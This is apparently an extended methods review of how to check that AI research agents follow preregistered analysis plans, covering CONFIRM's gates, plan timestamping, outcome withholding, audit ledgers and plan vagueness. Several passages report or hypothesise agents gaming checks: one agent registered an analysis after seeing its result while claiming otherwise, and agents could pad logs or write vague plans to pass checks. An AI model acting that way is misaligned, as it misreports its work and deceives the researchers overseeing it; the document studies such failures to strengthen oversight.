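where *V* is the variance of the scores so far and *K*(*N*) is a factor that grows with the number of trials, *N*. A mediocre trial increases *K*(*N*), but it also reduces the variance. After 100 trials, one more with an average score raises *K*(*N*) by about 0.1% and lowers √*V* by about 0.5%, so the threshold falls. An agent could therefore help its favourite strategy pass by filling the log with dull near-copies of earlier ones. Gençay's remedies are to set a minimum variance in advance or to never let the threshold fall.

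Bonferroni's correction avoids this problem because every extra test makes it stricter, but it can be too strict. Gençay found that 100 trials in his searches amounted to six to eight independent ones, because many strategies rose and fell together. Bonferroni would require a p-value of 0.0005 for 100 tests and about 0.006 for eight. If an agent honestly logs dozens of variations on one test, a real effect could therefore miss a threshold it would have met had the agent left them out of the log.

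### Results on 489 claims

Wei and colleagues tested CONFIRM on NeuroClaimBench, a set of 489 claims that a program can check against existing brain scans. The set includes 150 deliberately flawed controls, which a good checker should withhold. In 42 of them, the groups came from different sites in unequal proportions. Another 42 were based on the best of many tests without correction, and 42 used randomly shuffled diagnoses. The remaining controls had too few participants (21) or an effect that didn't replicate (3).

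Most of the other claims could not be labelled as supported or unsupported, because the team found no direct evidence for or against them in the literature. The main comparison uses 46 labelled claims, 31 supported by published research and 15 unsupported. Language models assessed the published evidence, and neuroimaging experts reviewed and finalised the labels.

The team compared CONFIRM with four alternatives. The first was a fixed rule from VERITAS, a system that grades the evidence for a hypothesis. The second was a panel of three model judges that used prompts from NeuroClaw, a brain-imaging agent. The panel accepted a claim only if all three judges did. The third was a single model judge, and the fourth was a filter that accepted any result with p below 0.05 in the planned direction in every dataset. Each method received the same evidence, including how strongly site and scanner were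 associated with the groups.

| Method | Flawed controls accepted | Supported claims accepted (of 31) | Unsupported claims accepted (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERITAS rule | 38% | 20 | 6 |
| Panel of three model judges | 23% | 15 | 2 |
| Single model judge | 29% | 17 | 3 |
| Significance filter | 28% | 16 | 2 |
| CONFIRM, Screen | 3% | 19 | 6 |
| CONFIRM, Replicate | 1% | 15 | 2 |
| CONFIRM, Full | 0% | 15 | 2 |

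CONFIRM is far better than any alternative on the flawed controls, but not on the claims from the literature. There, the full version accepted 15 of the 31 supported claims and two of the 15 unsupported ones, the same numbers as the panel. The much simpler significance filter accepted 16 supported claims and two unsupported ones. With only 15 unsupported claims, small differences between methods mean little.

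According to the paper's abstract, CONFIRM accepts at most 3% of flawed controls while recovering up to 61% of supported claims (19 of 31). Both figures are for Screen, which also accepted six of the 15 unsupported claims, as many as the worst alternative did.

### How much the flawed controls prove

Wei and colleagues designed the controls to break requirements that CONFIRM's gates check, so the 0% shows that the code enforces its rules reliably. It doesn't measure how often CONFIRM would catch a flaw its gates don't cover.

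Nearly all of CONFIRM's advantage comes from one kind of control, claims with unbalanced sites, of which the alternatives accepted between 79% and 100%. Judging from the reported percentages, three of the four alternatives accepted only one or two of the other 108 controls. The VERITAS rule and the significance filter had no check for site differences, so their failure was predictable. The model judges' failure is more worrying, because they had the evidence and still endorsed most of the claims.

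The confound gate checks only site, scanner, field strength and software version. Head movement during a scan can also create false differences between groups, and the gate would not detect it. In a small study, the gate could also miss a problem with one of the four variables it checks, because it acts only when the association is statistically significant. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the gates cover only measured confounds and that passing them doesn't establish biological truth.

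The benchmark team also excluded 40 candidate items because the match between the question and the plan was ambiguous. This makes the scoring fairer, but it leaves out the difficult step of writing a plan for an ambiguous question, which an agent in ordinary use has to do. Hashing the plan would not reveal that it tests the wrong thing.

### What strictness costs

Across all 51 literature-supported claims, including those about patterns over many brain regions, Full withheld 59%. In the second dataset, 87% of the withheld claims failed to replicate. Wei and colleagues conclude that these effects appear in the literature but don't hold in these datasets under a plan fixed in advance.

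This is plausible, since published research is subject to selective reporting. A non-significant result in the second dataset could also mean that the dataset was too small to detect a real effect. But 73% of the withheld claims failed the search-history gate and 73% failed the stability gate. Neither gate depends on the second dataset, so its size can't be the whole explanation. Whatever the reason, Full will withhold many claims that the literature supports.

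The team also reran claims on data it had kept out of the first verdicts. This is probably the most useful test of the gates, because it doesn't depend on planted flaws or labels from the literature. The replication gate passed 41 of 65 confirmed claims (63%) and 22 of 144 withheld claims (15%), so the verdicts were clearly somewhat predictive of which effects would appear again.

Only 16 of the 65 confirmed claims passed all five gates again. Much of this drop came from the power gate, which 39 claims failed, probably because the new samples were smaller. For 22 of those claims, it was the only gate they failed. But 24 confirmed claims failed to replicate, so "confirmed" doesn't mean that a finding is settled.

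### Auditing an existing agent

CONFIRM can also check another agent's work after it has finished, if that agent's plan was timestamped before the results. Wei and colleagues tested this by letting the panel of three model judges report a claim only if Full also accepted it. The panel's acceptance of flawed controls fell from 23% to 0%.

That fall was inevitable, because Full accepts none of those controls by itself. The more informative result is that the panel, with the extra check, kept all 15 of the supported claims it had accepted. But the panel was judging plans that the team had already locked, so the experiment didn't test whether CONFIRM could count the tests in a long, untidy log from an agent working freely.

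### Separating the lock from the gates

CONFIRM has a lock that stops the agent from changing the plan after it sees the results, and gates that test whether the planned result is strong enough to report. The benchmark tests only the gates, because every method was applied to the same locked plans. Measuring the lock's effect would require running the same agent with and without it and counting the switched outcomes.

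The gates can't replace the lock. Suppose the agent in the walking study tests hours of sleep in an unrecorded session, finds nothing, and then writes a plan that names self-rated sleep quality as the primary outcome. Only one test would be on record, so the result could pass every gate. A lock isn't enough without the gates either, since all the controls with unbalanced sites had a locked plan that the scripts followed exactly, and the comparison was still misleading.

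Wei and colleagues also removed one gate at a time from Full to see which ones mattered.

| Gate removed | Increase in flawed controls accepted | Increase in unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Search history | 0 points | 0 points |
| Confounds | 24 points | 0 points |
| Power | 1 point | 0 points |
| Stability | 0 points | 0 points |
| Replication | 2 points | 26 points |

The search-history gate seems to contribute nothing largely because the other gates overlap with it. The stability gate uses the same corrected threshold, and lucky findings rarely replicate. Screen requires neither stability nor replication and still accepted no more than five of the 150 controls, so the search-history gate must have rejected many of the claims selected from a large number of tests. It would matter more in the walking study, which could not meet a higher standard than Screen because the employer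 has only one group of workers and no second dataset.

Locking the plan doesn't guarantee that the code implements it correctly, either. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* discloses that its code implemented two safeguards, a leak check and a spending guard, more narrowly than the registration described. The registered text's hash could stay the same despite this mismatch. CONFIRM reduces this risk by using one set of scripts to read every plan, so researchers can test the scripts once and reuse them. However, a mistake in those scripts would affect every study.

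### Giving the check to another agent

Some systems leave the comparison to a language model. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of more than 50 agents that ran psychology research with human participants. The system produced three studies of visual memory and mental imagery from one dataset, collected online from 288 people.

One agent writes a preregistration with the hypotheses, variables, exclusion criteria and planned analyses, and a review agent evaluates the research plan. When the data arrive, other agents propose cleaning rules, and a validation agent checks that they agree with the preregistration. Coding agents then run the analysis. Wehr and colleagues don't report how accurate the validation agent is.

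The finished papers suggest that locking the plan isn't enough. Human experts who reviewed the third study found confusing statements about a threshold that was 70% in the preregistration and 65% in the analysis. A simple deterministic check would have flagged the difference. The same study needed 566 participants by its own calculation, but only 277 provided usable data. A power gate like CONFIRM's would probably have flagged this too, although the right response might have been to report the shortfall rather than withhold the study.

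The preregistrations were still useful. In the first study, only two of the five hypotheses were supported, and only partially. Wehr and colleagues argue that a system biased towards its own expectations would have confirmed more of its hypotheses. This is reasonable evidence that the agents didn't rewrite their predictions to match the results, though it doesn't rule out smaller changes such as the shifted threshold.

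Agents that review other agents may also catch problems that nobody has written a rule for. When the team removed the reviewer from the analysis stage and reran a study three times, one run failed completely and another produced an incomplete paper. The remaining analyses used much smaller samples and some unsuitable regressions. The team didn't test the system without the validation agent, so the experiment can't show how much the check against the preregistration contributed.

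### Keeping a researcher in charge

*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes Brain Researcher, another platform for brain-imaging analysis, in which code checks whatever the researcher can specify in advance and the researcher decides the rest.

Before an analysis starts, a "commitment card" can record the question, the permitted alternative analyses, and the criteria for success and failure. A hash of the card makes later edits detectable. Some rules block a plan, for instance one that would let test data influence the model. Others produce a warning, which the researcher can address with an extra analysis or a caveat.

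Afterwards, a "claim card" lists the checks that the claim passed and failed and gives it one of six states: accepted, qualified, revised, blocked, rejected or deferred. A qualified claim holds only under stated conditions, and a deferred claim needs further evidence, such as a replication.

This is more informative than CONFIRM's choice between confirming and withholding, but it is also more lenient. Chen and colleagues print a sample card from an earlier project that predicted behaviour from brain connections. After adjustment for demographic factors and IQ, the correlation between predicted and actual behaviour fell from 0.190 to 0.105, which is 55% of its original value and below the required 70%. The card is still labelled "accepted", with a note that the result isn't robust to the adjustment, so a reader who sees only the label will miss the failed check.

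A schizophrenia study shows why the researcher is still needed. The hypothesis was that patients and healthy people differ more in the connections between brain networks than in those within them. After a server fault, a general-purpose coding agent took over and counted every significant result as support, even when the difference was in the opposite direction from the one predicted. The hypothesis appeared to have almost universal support, and the automated review missed the mistake. A person found it by reading the code and looking at the results.

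With correct scoring, 12 of 24 comparisons supported the hypothesis, and all 12 used one of the same two of the four measures of connection. The team then added a rule that checks the direction of an effect. CONFIRM's plans already include the expected direction, so its scripts would probably have caught this error, but only because its designers thought of that check in advance.

Chen and colleagues later tried the review system on 60 sample cases. It blocked none of the five valid claims and accepted none of the 16 invalid ones, though that result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 19%. The team assembled the cases after discovering the direction error, and describes the test as a check of internal consistency, not an estimate of how many flawed claims would get through in real research. They demonstrate the sealed commitment card on only one released example. The schizophrenia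 study had no card because the review took place after the analysis and used hypotheses from the collaborator's own protocol.

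## How can a checker know that the plan came before the results?

A hash like CONFIRM's makes later edits to a plan detectable, but it doesn't reveal what the agent did before writing the plan. Suppose the agent in the walking study tests all six outcomes on Monday, finds an effect only on self-rated sleep quality, and locks a plan for that outcome on Tuesday. When it runs the analysis again, the plan, code and report match, so a checker has nothing to flag. But the second run was certain to find the same effect, because the same code gives the same p-value on the same data.

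Some methodologists call this PARKing, short for preregistering after the results are known. It needn't be dishonest, because agents need trial runs to find bugs. Vaccaro encourages pilot tests as long as the registration states where piloting ends and confirmatory testing begins. The agent could, for example, debug its code on a copy of the data in which someone has shuffled the labels showing which workers took part in the programme. That would expose most coding errors without revealing whether the programme worked.

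### What each kind of record establishes

| Record | What it establishes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The plan is identical to the text that someone hashed | It carries no date of its own |
| File timestamp | When the computer's clock last registered a change to the file | Anyone who controls the computer can reset it |
| Version-control commit (a saved version of a project's files) | The content of the plan and its place in the sequence of versions | The date comes from the researcher's computer, and the owner can rewrite the sequence |
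| Third-party registration | The plan existed by a date that an outside body recorded | The researcher may already have seen the results |

A deterministic check can test whether the plan's commit comes before the first commit that contains a result. The order of commits is more useful for this than their dates. In Git, the most widely used version-control system, each commit includes the hash of the one before it, so inserting a plan before an existing result changes the hash of every later commit. Anyone with an older copy of the project would notice the change.

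A registry's timestamp is stronger evidence than one from a clock the researcher controls, and some registries also keep every earlier version of an entry. A researcher who wants to keep the plan private can register only its hash. But if an agent runs tests on Monday and files its plan on Tuesday, the registry will show the correct filing date and no trace of the earlier tests. None of these records can rule out a run that nobody logged.

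### How three recent studies dated their plans

*Scientific Agents* tested whether profession-specific instructions make an AI agent more accurate. It relied on the weakest of these records, a local timestamp from about 35 minutes before the first main run. The author didn't commit the plan to version control until the next morning, after the original runs, so the commit can't show that the plan came first. The only evidence is the timestamp and a log that the author kept himself. He had little reason to backdate the plan, though, because the study came from the company that publishes the instructions and found that they cost more without improving accuracy.

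Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, studied why a small game-playing model does worse when the game doesn't pause for its decisions. They hashed the plan for each preregistered experiment before opening its random seeds, the numbers from which the simulator generates particular games. The routine is sensible, but the paper prints the first 12 of each hash's 64 characters alongside the results, and the researchers promise to release the plans and hashes on publication. A hash that first becomes public with the results can't prove that the plan came first. Posting it to a registry on the day they froze the plan would have fixed this.

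Anyone with the simulator can run a seed at any time, so readers must take the researchers' word that no one had run it before the plan was filed. Five of Shin and colleagues' registered studies list the same 30 seeds, so whoever wrote the later plans could already have seen results from those games. One of the five extended an earlier study from three pairs of runs to five, and the two new pairs reversed the first reading. Shin and colleagues report both readings, and they repeated the main comparison on new games. A stronger procedure would generate the seeds from a public random number, such as a lottery draw, announced after the plan is on file.

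The clearest case of late registration is in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*. The AI agent that ran its studies computed one comparison, committed the result, and registered the analysis a day later in a document stating that the registration came first. The paper discloses this, and the project has withdrawn the document and now treats the analysis as unregistered. An earlier amendment had fixed the basic method but not some details, such as a secondary version that excluded cases where the rater abstained.

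A model judge that read only the registration would have found a clear statement that the plan came first. Ordinary code could have shown that this was false by comparing the plan's commit with the result's. But that evidence existed only because the agent had committed its result promptly. If the agent had waited two days to commit the result, the plan would have appeared first in the repository.

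The same project had two less serious lapses. The agent committed one amendment together with the test items it governed, so a checker can't tell which came first. It committed another amendment after two pilot readings that the amendment was supposed to govern. An operator could prevent both lapses with software that blocks a run until an outside server has received the plan.

### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

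All these records show when the plan was written, but not whether the researcher already knew the result. The protocol by Thomas and colleagues ensures that the result can't exist when the plan is registered. It is for studies in which a language model produces the data, for instance by reading food diaries and judging who ate less. Ordinary preregistration offers little protection in such studies because the researcher can try many prompts on a released model and then register the one that worked.

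The protocol has four steps:

1. Develop the whole procedure on current models, with as much trial and error as necessary.
2. Register the procedure, including the exact prompts and settings, along with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. Wait for the first eligible model to come out.
4. Run the registered analysis on that model and report the result.

The eligibility rule must be written carefully, because a researcher who could reject an inconvenient model could again choose models by their results. Thomas and colleagues want an outsider to be able to tell from the registration whether any new release qualifies. They suggest naming the model families and setting limits in advance on price, benchmark scores and the share of unusable answers. The plan should also cover what happens if a completely new family appears.

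The team tested the protocol on two tasks with known answers. In the first, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or by AI. The reviews predate public chatbots, so the true share of AI-written reviews is presumably 0%. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and chose the day with fewer calories. There was no intervention between the two days, and the second day had fewer calories in about half the pairs. A researcher claiming that a diet programme worked would want the models to choose the second day more often than that.

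The team ran both tasks on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, using 11 configurations of prompt and settings. Some were neutral, while others hinted at the wanted answer, for example by describing polished wording as a possible sign of AI. The team counted a configuration as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of pairs.

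Let *H*(*m*, *c*) be 1 if configuration *c* is a successful hack on model *m*, and 0 if it isn't. Let *m*′ be the next released model that gives usable answers with the same configuration. Then

mitigation rate = (number of pairs *m*, *c* with *H*(*m*, *c*) = 1 and *H*(*m*′, *c*) = 0) / (number of pairs with *H*(*m*, *c*) = 1 for which *m*′ exists)

For example, under one configuration, which gave the models ten pairs of diaries at a time, GPT 5.4 chose the second day in 55% of pairs. The next model, xAI's Grok 4.20, chose it in 50%, so the protocol would have stopped that hack. Under another configuration, which made the models' answers more random, GPT 5.4 chose the second day in 54% of pairs and Grok 4.20 in 58%, so the protocol would not have stopped that one.

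| Test | Hacks | Stopped by the next model | Mitigation rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9% (53.5% to 87.5%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 72.7% (58.2% to 83.7%) |
| Prospective test, both tasks | 7 | 6 | 85.7% |

The team followed its own protocol in the prospective test. It registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before Grok 4.20 came out. Anyone can check that order without trusting the researchers' files. The test is small, and its seven hacks also appear in the two rows above it. All seven involve the same two models, so they are closer to one trial of the protocol than to seven.

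### How much protection the protocol gives

A mitigation rate of 73% means that about a quarter of the hacks still worked, far above the 5% error rate that readers expect from a significance test. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the threshold for counting a hack was low. A fair coin tossed 100 times lands heads at least 53 times in about 31% of attempts. Thomas and colleagues calculate that the diary result would need to reach 59% to be significant in a one-sided test, and only two of the 44 hacks did. They chose the lower threshold to detect small shifts.

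In the diary task, searching for a hack on the old model gave the researcher almost no advantage on the new one. The results for each model imply that about 24% of all usable combinations of model and configuration crossed the bar, and 27% of the hacks carried over. In the review task, about 12% of combinations crossed the bar and 26% of the hacks carried over. Some hacks in this task seemed to exploit a weakness that several models shared, such as a tendency to label more reviews as AI-written when reading ten at once.

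The protocol held up fairly well against more cunning researchers. The mitigation rate was still at least 60% when they registered the configuration with the most extreme result, or the one that had worked on the most models so far. It was at least 50% when they restricted the eligible models to one company's, though these estimates rest on few cases. When the team resampled the diaries to create a real difference between the days, testing the next model detected it about as often as testing the same model again.

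Waiting for a better model would not be enough without registration. Two other configurations each made Grok 4.20 choose the second day in 58% of pairs, so a researcher free to search through configurations on the new model could easily have found a hack. Four of the six models released after the registration had at least one hack.

A researcher could also file many registrations and report only the one that works. If each had a 27% chance of success and the outcomes were independent, five registrations would give a 79% chance of at least one success. Thomas and colleagues reply that this problem affects all preregistration, and that registries already discourage it. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate submissions, and OSF, another registry, eventually makes every registration public. An agent can reword a plan in seconds, so a near-duplicate filter may not stop it for long.

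The wait for the next eligible model is short, at least for now. A researcher who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited 14.5 days on average.

The protocol's main limitation is its scope. Thomas and colleagues tested two yes-or-no tasks with 100 items each, and their imagined researcher changed only the configuration, never the data. A new model can't correct a chance pattern in the data. Suppose the people in a diet study happened to eat less on the second day. Every competent model would find the same false effect, and a researcher who had picked that group after seeing the effect could still pass the protocol with it. The protocol also can't help with the walking study as planned, because the wristbands have already recorded the hours of sleep and no language model is involved in measuring them.

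### Keeping the agent away from the data

For ordinary data, the most direct remedy is to withhold the outcomes until the plan is on file. The employer could give the agent the workers' ages, job grades and earlier sleep records, and release the week-8 outcomes only after receiving the plan. The agent then couldn't do an unlogged run before filing the plan, because it wouldn't have the outcomes. This requires someone other than the agent to control the files, and it works only once, because whoever writes a plan after the release may have seen the results.

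If the agent needs real outcomes to develop its analysis, the employer can hold back part of the sample as holdout data. But holding back half the workers for the final test would cut that test's chance of detecting a modest effect from about 74% to about 45%.

A data custodian can go further by never releasing the data. The agent submits code, and the custodian runs it and returns the result. This suits medical or personnel records, which often can't leave the organisation anyway. The custodian also knows exactly how many analyses the agent has run on the data, which is needed to correct for multiplicity. The agent still learns from each result, so if it can submit 50 versions, it can search almost as freely as if it had the file. The custodian therefore has to limit the number of submissions or report it with the result.

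When the agent must have the data, its operator can at least route its commands and model calls through an external server that records them in a file the agent can't edit. CrossAudit, the checking system in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, does part of this. It writes every model call to a ledger with its cost and a hash of the prompt, and issues a receipt that ties each approval to the exact commit it covers. In the study, however, one model received its prompts by direct call instead of through the usual audit call. This was disclosed and did no harm, but a ledger is complete only if the agent can't run commands or call models without being recorded.

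Logs also get lost by accident. In *Scientific Agents*, software restarted 19 stuck jobs, and nobody kept the raw results of the interrupted attempts. Later runs may have overwritten some of them. The study's checks suggest that this made little difference to its conclusion, but a checker counting the attempts would have got the wrong number. Even a perfect outside log covers only the sessions that pass through it. An operator with a copy of the data can run the same agent on another computer, so logging protects better against misconduct by the agent than by the operator.

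### Public data that the model may already know

Withholding the data or leaving it with a custodian doesn't work for a public dataset, because anyone can download it. A language model may also have read a well-known dataset, or dozens of papers about it, during training. Human analysts have this problem to a lesser degree. An agent asked to plan a study of exercise and sleep in a famous health survey could, on its first attempt, name the outcome that gave a positive result in earlier papers. Even if the log was complete and accurate, and the plan was registered before the agent opened the data, the plan would still depend on the results.

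Waiting for a new model would probably make this worse, since later models tend to have seen more. The same problem may have affected the test by Thomas and colleagues, who took both their datasets from a public website. A model that recognised the reviews as from 2020 would call them human-written whatever the prompt suggested, and the hack would fail for a reason that wouldn't apply to unfamiliar data.

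When a dataset is public, the best remedy is to use data that didn't exist when the model was trained, such as the survey's next annual wave. If the researcher registers the plan before the wave comes out, the wave's publication date shows that the plan came before the results, as a model's release date can. If no new data are coming, an outside log can still show how many tests the agent ran in this project, but not how many were run for the papers in the model's training data. A positive result on data the model may already know about is therefore better treated as exploratory, however early the agent filed its plan.

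## What can a checker do with a plan too vague to break?

Proof that a plan came first is useful only if the plan ruled out some outcomes or analyses. Suppose the agent in the walking study registers one sentence before it receives any data: "We will test whether the programme improves health, with suitable controls." It can then report hours of sleep, night wakings or mood, adjust for any variables, and still match the plan, so a checker would correctly find no deviation.

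A plan's informativeness (how much it rules out) is separate from adherence (whether the agent followed it). In *The effectiveness of preregistration*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues registered a study of plans in psychology and planned to measure the two separately, as strictness and consistency.

A checker that only counts deviations rewards vague plans. An agent that makes forty exact commitments and breaks two of them looks worse than an agent that registers the sentence above, which is too vague to break. Cummins and colleagues note that registrations often lack enough detail for anyone to deviate from them. Most vague plans are probably accidental, but a later section considers whether agents could learn to write them on purpose.

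### Counting the analyses a plan permits

One way to measure vagueness is to count a plan's admissible analyses, meaning all the distinct analyses that its wording permits. Take a somewhat better plan for the walking study: "We will test whether the programme improves sleep, excluding workers with too few recorded nights and adjusting for suitable characteristics." A reader might list these options:

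| Choice left open | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Hours of sleep; night wakings; self-rated sleep quality | 3 |
| Exclusions | Fewer than four nights; fewer than six nights | 2 |
| Covariates (variables the model adjusts for) | None; earlier sleep; age and job grade; all three | 4 |
| Model | Ordinary regression; a version that gives extreme values less weight | 2 |

The plan therefore permits 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 48 analyses. If the programme had no effect and the 48 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95^48, or about 91%.

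That figure is much too high, because the tests share most of their data. Excluding workers with fewer than six nights leaves nearly the same people as excluding those with fewer than four. If the programme group happens to contain more good sleepers, that will skew both analyses. With two tests, a correlation of 0.9 between the test statistics lowers the chance of at least one false positive from about 10% to about 7%.

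A rough calculation for the whole plan treats the 48 analyses as three families of 16, one for each outcome. If the 16 versions within a family always agreed and the three outcomes were unrelated, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95^3, or 14%. In fact, the versions sometimes disagree, which raises the chance, and the outcomes are related, which lowers it. The true figure depends on the data, but it is probably far closer to 14% than to 91%.

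The count matters even if the agent runs only one of the 48. As in the minimum-wage example, an agent that looks at the data before choosing its test might have chosen another test if the data had been different. A checker can't detect that freedom by counting the tests in the log, but a precise plan removes it.

### How specific have human plans been?

Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, scored 105 psychology plans from OSF on 29 choices that can influence a result. Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues (2016) had listed 34 such choices in *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies*, and these 29 are the ones a reader can assess from the plan alone.

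They wanted plans to be specific, precise and exhaustive. A specific plan describes every phase of the research in detail, a precise one has only one possible interpretation, and an exhaustive one explicitly excludes any other procedure. For example, a plan to "use the Rosenberg self-esteem scale" doesn't settle whether the researcher will use every question on it or how they will combine the answers.

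Each choice scored 0 if the plan didn't restrict it at all, 1 if the plan restricted it partly, 2 if the plan was specific and precise, and 3 if it was also exhaustive. Of the 105 plans, 53 used an almost unstructured form and 52 used a structured one with 26 questions. The median plan averaged 0.57 on the unstructured form and 0.81 on the structured one. The best of the 105 plans averaged 1.47. The table shows the results for some of the choices that matter most to a checker.

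| Choice | Not restricted at all: unstructured | Not restricted at all: structured | Fully specified (2 or 3): unstructured | Fully specified (2 or 3): structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | 81% | 29% | 0% | 6% |
| Outliers | 85% | 58% | 9% | 23% |
| Inclusion and exclusion criteria | 45% | 15% | 28% | 35% |
| Statistical model | 38% | 2% | 23% | 33% |
| Criteria for drawing conclusions | 85% | 2% | 2% | 10% |

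All 105 plans scored 0 on preventing the researcher from choosing another primary outcome, partly because the strict scoring gave points only to plans that said the confirmatory analysis would include no other outcome. Most researchers probably thought that naming one outcome was enough. Other omissions are harder to interpret. As Bakker and colleagues note, if a plan doesn't mention outliers, the researcher may intend to keep them all or to decide later.

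Plans in economics and political science had similar gaps. Ofosu and Posner (2021), in *Pre-Analysis Plans*, examined 195 plans registered between 2011 and 2016. According to a World Bank blog post on their results, 90% of the plans stated a clear hypothesis, but only 68% gave the exact statistical model. The choice of control variables was unclear in 44%. A quarter of the plans explained how missing data would be handled, and 8% covered outliers. Many plans also listed a large number of hypotheses, and 21% had between 21 and 50. Even with an exact plan, a researcher testing 50 hypotheses can choose among many results unless the plan also specifies which hypothesis is primary or how to correct for multiple tests.

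More recent plans scored better, but on an easier test. In *A Cross-Sectional Study of the Completeness of Preregistrations by Psychological Authors*, Hahn, Glöckner and colleagues (2025) checked one plan from each of 146 articles published in 2020 for six elements: the predicted results, the variables, the sample size, the exclusion criteria, the planned analyses and a time stamp. They found all six in 53% of the plans. But the coders recorded only whether each element was present, so a plan could pass with an entry too vague to restrict anything.

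A plan's rating depends on the scale used. When Hahn and colleagues applied their six elements to the plans that Bakker's team had scored, the structured and unstructured forms no longer differed in their scores.

van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, used a more practical standard, which they call producibility: whether someone could properly conduct the study from the information in the plan. They assessed 300 preregistered psychology studies and found that the plans often lacked methodological details. Definitions of the variables were generally better than other parts. IOPS's *Olmo van den Akker*, a Dutch graduate school's summary of his doctoral thesis, lists the hypotheses, statistical models and criteria for drawing conclusions as typically not very well described.

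The study's comparison of templates is disputed. The team found that longer templates typically yielded more producible plans, and that plans on the short AsPredicted form were especially thin. Simonsohn (2024) argued in *A Hidden Confound in a Psych Methods Pre‑registrations Critique* that something other than the template could explain the difference. van den Akker replied in *Response to Colada 120* with a list of findings that don't rely on comparing templates, including the overall assessment of producibility.

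### Does a detailed plan change the results?

If vague plans leave researchers free to search for a positive result, preregistration alone should make little difference. *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2025) compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 matched studies that weren't preregistered, and found no association between preregistration and statistical significance or effect size. The paper concludes that preregistration didn't appear to prevent p-hacking. But the estimate for significance was imprecise, and the preregistered studies had larger samples (960 people on average, against 537). Larger studies detect more real effects, which could have hidden a drop in false positives.

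For *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) collected 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in economics. Preregistered trials as a whole showed about as much sign of p-hacking as other trials, but preregistered trials with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less. This may be partly because researchers who write complete plans are more careful anyway, but it is also what we would expect if plans work by ruling analyses out.

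### Required fields

The simplest remedy is a form that the agent must complete before it gets the data. Bakker and colleagues' results suggest that this helps most where the form has a direct question. The structured form had one about the criteria for drawing conclusions, and only 2% of its plans left that choice entirely open, compared with 85% on the other form. The structured form had no question about violated statistical assumptions, and 85% of its plans didn't restrict how the researcher would handle them.

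Some of the improvement may have come from review, because Center for Open Science staff checked the structured plans for completeness as part of a prize competition. *Restriction of Researcher Degrees of Freedom Through the Psychological Research Preregistration-Quantitative Template* offers some evidence that forms and reviews both help. Its 103 plans on a very detailed template were stricter than 52 on the structured OSF form, and the 29 of those 103 that had been peer reviewed were stricter than the rest. But researchers chose their own template, so careful researchers may have preferred the longer one. Strict plans also didn't guarantee adherence, since about 74% of the 19 published articles it checked had undeclared deviations.

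A completed field can still be vague. Nearly every plan on the structured form had an entry about the criteria for drawing conclusions, but 88% of the plans only partly restricted that choice. For an agent's plan, software can require a number for the exclusion limit, a column name for the outcome and a formula for the model, as CONFIRM's plans do, and withhold the data until every entry is valid.

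Human researchers would find this tedious. preregr's *Preregistration Template for Secondary Data Analysis* acknowledges that its 25 questions may be overwhelming, and makes none of them mandatory. A post on Data Colada, the blog that published Simonsohn's critique, objects to long plans because readers seldom finish them, and a plan is useful only if someone reads it alongside the paper. The post points out that the preregistration for the study of 300 plans ran to 6,247 words. These objections matter less here because an agent can fill in a long form quickly and a checker can read all of it. A person verifying the checker's work would still benefit from a one-page version with the primary outcome at the top.

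### Scoring the plan before the run

A model judge could also score the plan with a scale like Bakker's and return it to the agent if the score is too low. Bakker and colleagues did something similar by hand with their own preregistration, revising it until a coder who hadn't helped create the scoring rules gave it full marks. Coding a plan took about two hours, so automation would save a lot of time.

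Setting a minimum score for each important choice is better than averaging across all of them, because an average gives the choice of software package the same weight as the choice of primary outcome. A plan could get full marks on 28 of the 29 choices, leave the primary outcome open, and still average 2.9 out of 3. The operator can also tell the agent in advance that anything missing from the plan counts as unplanned, so the plan doesn't need to rule out other outcomes explicitly.

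It is unclear how reliable a judge's scores would be, since even the human coders often disagreed. Two coders gave the same score 75% of the time, and they counted the same number of hypotheses in only 14% of plans.

### Making vagueness count against the agent

If the final score leaves out the items that RegCheck marks "insufficient evidence", an agent benefits from having as many of them as possible. The operator can instead fix a list of items in advance (ten in the example below) and count every unsettled one as a failure.

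| | Vague plan | Precise plan |
|---|---|---|
| Items that the plan settles | 2 | 9 |
| Items that the plan settles and the agent follows | 2 | 8 |
| Score if unsettled items are left out | 100% | 89% |
| Score if unsettled items count as failures | 20% | 80% |

The operator has to supply the list, because an agent that could add its own items might fill the plan with commitments that are easy to keep, such as the version of Python it will use.

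This rule can be unfair if it ignores the reason for the verdict, which may be a failed search or a missing supplement rather than a vague plan. The checker should therefore assess the plan before there is a report. If an item is already unsettled then, the agent can fix it or accept the penalty. If the plan was clear and the report doesn't mention the item, the checker should record an omission rather than a vague plan.

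### Giving the plan to independent programmers

A more demanding test is to give the plan to two programmers who can't talk to each other and ask each to write the analysis code. If both programs give the same number of participants, the same estimate and the same p-value on the same data, the plan has probably settled every choice that affects the result. If the results differ, the first line of code where the programs diverge usually shows what the plan left open. This is close to van den Akker and colleagues' idea of producibility, but it replaces a rater's opinion with a comparison that ordinary code can make.

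The programmers can use invented data instead of the real outcomes. The data should include awkward cases, such as workers with five recorded nights, missing ages, or a wristband that recorded 24 hours of sleep. Two programs may give the same results on clean data but treat the worker with five nights differently.

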